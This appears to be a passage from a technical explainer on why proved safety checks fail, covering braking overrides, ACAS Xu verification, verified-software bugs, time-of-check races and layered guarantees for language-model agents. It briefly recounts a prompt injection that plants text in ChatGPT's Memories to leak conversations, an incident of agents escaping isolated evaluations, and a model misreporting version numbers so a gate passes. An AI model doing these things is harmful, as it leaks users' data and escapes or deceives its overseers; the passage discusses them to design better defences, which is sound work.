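| The checking code is correct | A programmer confuses feet with metres | The gate reads "1,000" as 1 |
| Nothing relevant changes between check and action | A pedestrian steps into the road | The user revokes access just after the check |

The dispute over world models mostly concerns the first row, but the other four can defeat a guarantee just as completely.

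### A correct braking check on a wet road

The override check described earlier let a car travelling at 20 metres per second accelerate when the obstacle was 60 metres away. The check was designed for brakes that deliver 5 metres per second squared, but on a wet road they might deliver only 3.

1. At 60 metres, the check calculates that the car can accelerate for half a second and still stop, so it allows the acceleration.
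2. Half a second later, the car is doing 21 metres per second and is 49.75 metres from the obstacle. The check refuses any more acceleration, and the fallback controller brakes fully.
3. The car's speed *v* when it reaches the obstacle satisfies *v*² = 21² − 2 × 3 × 49.75 = 142.5, so it hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second, or 43 kilometres per hour.

The code did what its specification required. The safety proof is valid, but it applies only to a car that starts in the safe set, and this one didn't. With the true braking value, a car at 20 metres per second needs 66.7 metres to stop. Even if the fallback had braked 60 metres from the obstacle, the car would have hit it at 6.3 metres per second. A check that used the true value would have blocked the acceleration at any distance below 83.75 metres.

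### Two results about the same aircraft networks

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how a whole system can be unsafe even when a proof about one of its components is correct. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. Researchers compressed its original lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes into 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses among them based on its previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

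In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of single networks. One property, that a network should never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, held for all 42 networks they tested. Some other properties failed or remained undecided. One failed on 35 networks, although this turned out to be acceptable behaviour, and another failed on the only network it concerned. The solver used rounded arithmetic, which the paper acknowledges does not guarantee correct results. These properties are still a standard test for newer tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used them as 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas the original checks took from seconds to days.

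Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice avoids collisions. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from every state in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation, then worked backwards to find which earlier states and advice could lead there. To keep the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. The search found near-collisions, which they then replayed on the original networks without rounding.

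It usually took less than a minute to find a case where the original networks failed:

- A slow aircraft starts turning as soon as the intruder comes within range, about 18.5 kilometres away, but does not get clear in time.
- An aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into that path.
- The advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. The likely cause is that the angle to the intruder jumped from one end of its scale to the other, from −180° to 180°.

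Both results are right because they concern different things. Katz and colleagues proved statements about one output of one network, whereas a collision depends on a series of outputs, often from several networks, and on how the aircraft moves between outputs. A network that advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead satisfies the property even if the turn is too late or in the wrong direction, and the next advice may reverse the turn.

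Random testing would have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number used in the system's original evaluation. When both aircraft started at the same height, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. When they started with vertical separation but were about to lose it, a near-collision occurred only about once in every 14 batches. In 150 million same-height simulations, no aircraft in a near-collision was flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second.

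They also proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe if the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It has its own assumptions, including that the intruder flies straight, and it checks for collisions only once a second.

A proof about a single network can show that the whole system is safe if engineers choose the property for that purpose. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does this for vertical collision avoidance. It starts from a set of actions already proved safe for unlimited time and checks that the network chooses only from that set. The induction is the same one used for an override's safe set, and it still relies on accurate equations of motion.

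### Where verified software fails

The checking code can also be wrong, even if someone has proved it correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers, all with machine-checked proofs. The 16 bugs mentioned earlier were in three places.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
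|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specifications and test conditions | 2 | A check repeated the condition that led to it, so it could never fail |

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered in more than eight months of searching. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so this is good evidence that verification works on the parts it covers. However, one of the 11 shim bugs crashed a function generated from verified code, because the proof did not cover how much memory the function would use.

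The other specification bug was that one system's specification did not rule out processing the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the system's detection of duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. If that system handled payments and the network delivered an order twice, it could pay the plumber twice without violating its specification. The system's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included duplicates.

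Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang, which would stop all payments if it happened to a fail-closed gate.

Three prototypes are too few to estimate how often verified software fails. The location of the bugs is more informative, because the boundary code was only a few hundred lines long, short enough to test thoroughly. The researchers' testing toolkit detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

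An agent's gate has a similar boundary, where software translates tool calls into the events that the rules mention. In Kekatos and colleagues' study of rules about approvals, this software recognised approvals by looking for "ack", as in "acknowledge", but those letters appeared in the names of unrelated Slack tools. It also misclassified some tools that only read data. Correcting both errors raised detection of successful attacks from 61.6% to 70.1%, with no change to the rules.

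Even with a perfect translation, a rule can be checked only if the records contain the relevant facts. The benchmark recordings in that study never included times, so they could not be used to check a rule such as "no payment without approval in the last 24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields that an agent's log should contain so that rules like this can be checked.

### Actions that bypass the check

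Security engineers call the third assumption complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents and finds that incomplete mediation contributed to three of them. In two others, the attacker tampered with something the system trusted. For example, text from an untrusted document could get into the "Memories" feature of ChatGPT's Mac app, which stores the user's preferences. The app would then send the user's later conversations to the attacker.

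The paper also cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from internal evaluations that were assumed to be isolated, and compromised real systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

A gate can consist of several checks in different places, as long as together they cover every route. For the payments assistant, the simplest way to do this is to give the bank credentials only to the gate. The assistant can then open the bank's website but cannot log in. This is easier to verify than a list of every way the assistant might reach the bank, but someone still has to make sure that the credentials are not stored anywhere the assistant can read.

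### Changes between the check and the action

Suppose the gate confirms that the user's access is active, the user revokes it a hundredth of a second later, and the gate then sends the payment. The check was correct when it ran, but the payment still breaks the rule.

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of this gap in the database study described earlier. One design read and checked the record, then made the change in a separate step. When the researchers forced another change between these steps every time, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe change, the same rate as with no check. Five of the eleven scenarios involved a harmful change, and the check missed all five.

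When other programs changed the records at random times, unsafe changes never exceeded 0.2% of attempts, even with sixteen programs running. The gap was short, so their changes rarely fell inside it. The 0.2% rate is a better guide to accidents, but the 45.5% rate is more relevant if an attacker can choose when to change the records.

The best remedy is to make the check part of the action. The software sends the database a single command to grant a role only if the approval is still valid, instead of checking the approval first and then granting the role. This produced no unsafe changes for the conditions the designers had listed, and was slightly faster than checking separately.

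Including a check for other users of a file in the delete command does not always make deletion safe. In one test, a program ran such a command while another program was starting to use the file. The command deleted the file in all 100 trials where the two operations overlapped, because the database used a snapshot from before the other program had finished. Deletion became safe only when both programs had to acquire the same lock first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds.

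Payments are harder because the permission and the money are usually in different systems. Zheng and colleagues tested a design that checked permission in one system and then made the change in another. With forced timing, 9.1% of attempts were unsafe, or one scenario in eleven, because the design missed every revocation that fell between the check and the change. They suggest that the receiving system should validate the authorisation when it makes the change. For the assistant, the bank would have to confirm that access was still active at the moment it moved the money. A gate in the user's own software cannot guarantee this without the bank's cooperation.

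The study also shows how a model's output can become part of the trusted base. Some gates refuse an action if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. When the agent itself reported the number it had read, 4.9% of decisions across three models led to unsafe changes. One model, Phi-4-mini, reported a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. If that number happened to match the record's new version, the check passed. When ordinary software stored the number at the time of reading, there were no unsafe changes.

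The half second between the car's checks is a similar gap. Each check allows for the car's own movement during that time, but not for a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead.

### Monitoring the assumptions and keeping them few

Engineers can address these assumptions in the design, most reliably by removing one altogether, as the combined database command does. They can also keep the trusted base small. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends minimal, purpose-built enforcement code that can withstand a hostile model. Fonseca and colleagues provide modest support for this advice, since the system with the fewest unverified components was the only one with no shim bugs.

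The remaining assumptions need monitoring, and, as with the icy road earlier, the warning must come early enough to act on. Comparing the car's actual braking with the expected value would reveal the wet road only once the car was braking, too late to prevent the crash. A rain sensor could warn earlier, but it would then be part of the trusted base, so the car should assume the road is wet whenever the sensor fails.

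Bensalem and colleagues organise such checks in their three-layer design for language-model agents. Each layer has a contract that states what it assumes, what it guarantees and how likely the guarantee is to hold. One layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it:

1. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's policies, such as leaving residents alone during rest periods.
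2. The second checks that current conditions are among those for which engineers have certified the robot. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
3. The third controls movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into its path and limits the force of its arm.

If a layer cannot carry out its part safely, it reports back so that the robot can make a new plan. In the car, the second layer would be responsible for the wet-road assumption and could lower the speed limit before any obstacle appeared.

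The chance that the whole system stays safe is the product of three probabilities: that the first guarantee holds, that the second holds when the first does, and that the third holds when both others do. With values of 99%, 98% and 99.9%, the result is 96.9%. At that rate per task, a robot that carried out 20 tasks a day would break a guarantee about once every day and a half. Stating the probabilities, rather than just claiming that a system is safe, makes it obvious when the system is not good enough.

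These numbers may change whenever a developer replaces the language model. A braking override avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for any controller. It therefore seems best to use hard limits wherever the system can measure the relevant quantities, and to use probabilities only for sensors, changing conditions and rules about meaning.

### Whether the layers fail together

People often multiply failure rates as if layers failed independently. Whether this is too optimistic depends on how the layers work together. In the care-home design, each layer checks something different, so all three have to work. In other designs, two checks test for the same violation, and either one can stop it. The table shows the chance of a safe outcome if each layer or check fails 1% of the time.

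| Design | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three layers must work | 97% | 97.03% | 99% |
| Either of two checks is enough | 100% | 99.99% | 99% |

Bensalem and colleagues say that assuming independence is pessimistic if layers tend to fail together, and the first row confirms this for their own design. For two checks on the same violation, the assumption is optimistic, because shared failures can make the true risk 100 times as high as the estimate.

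One of the paper's formulas is also wrong. It adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together to the 97% bound, and the paper presents the result as a minimum level of safety. If the only failure is a fault that disables all three layers 1% of the time, each of the three pairs adds 1% and the formula gives 100%, although the true figure is 99%. Adding only two-thirds of the total for the pairs would give a valid minimum. The error matters most when layers share a language model, because such faults are most likely then.

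The layers may well fail together. One misleading prompt can fool every layer that uses the same model. Using different models may help, but Bensalem and colleagues point out that leading models share much of their training data and that all the layers process the same plan. They recommend basing the movement layer on a separate model of the robot's physics. Ordinary code can share faults too. In the wet-road crash, the check and the fallback relied on the same braking value. Because that value was wrong, the check allowed the acceleration and the fallback could not stop the car.

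Developers can test for independence, but counting joint failures is slow. If two checks each miss 1% of violations independently, both should miss about one in 10,000. If developers tested 10,000 labelled violations and found no joint miss, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the joint miss rate is below about three in 10,000. A quicker test is to collect violations that the first check missed and give them to the second. If the checks are independent, the second should miss about 1 in 100 of these. If it misses 40 in 100, the joint miss rate is 0.4%, or 40 times what independence predicts.

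The result applies only to violations like those in the test. An attacker who finds an input that gets past both checks can use it repeatedly, so developers also need to test the checks together against people trying to defeat them.
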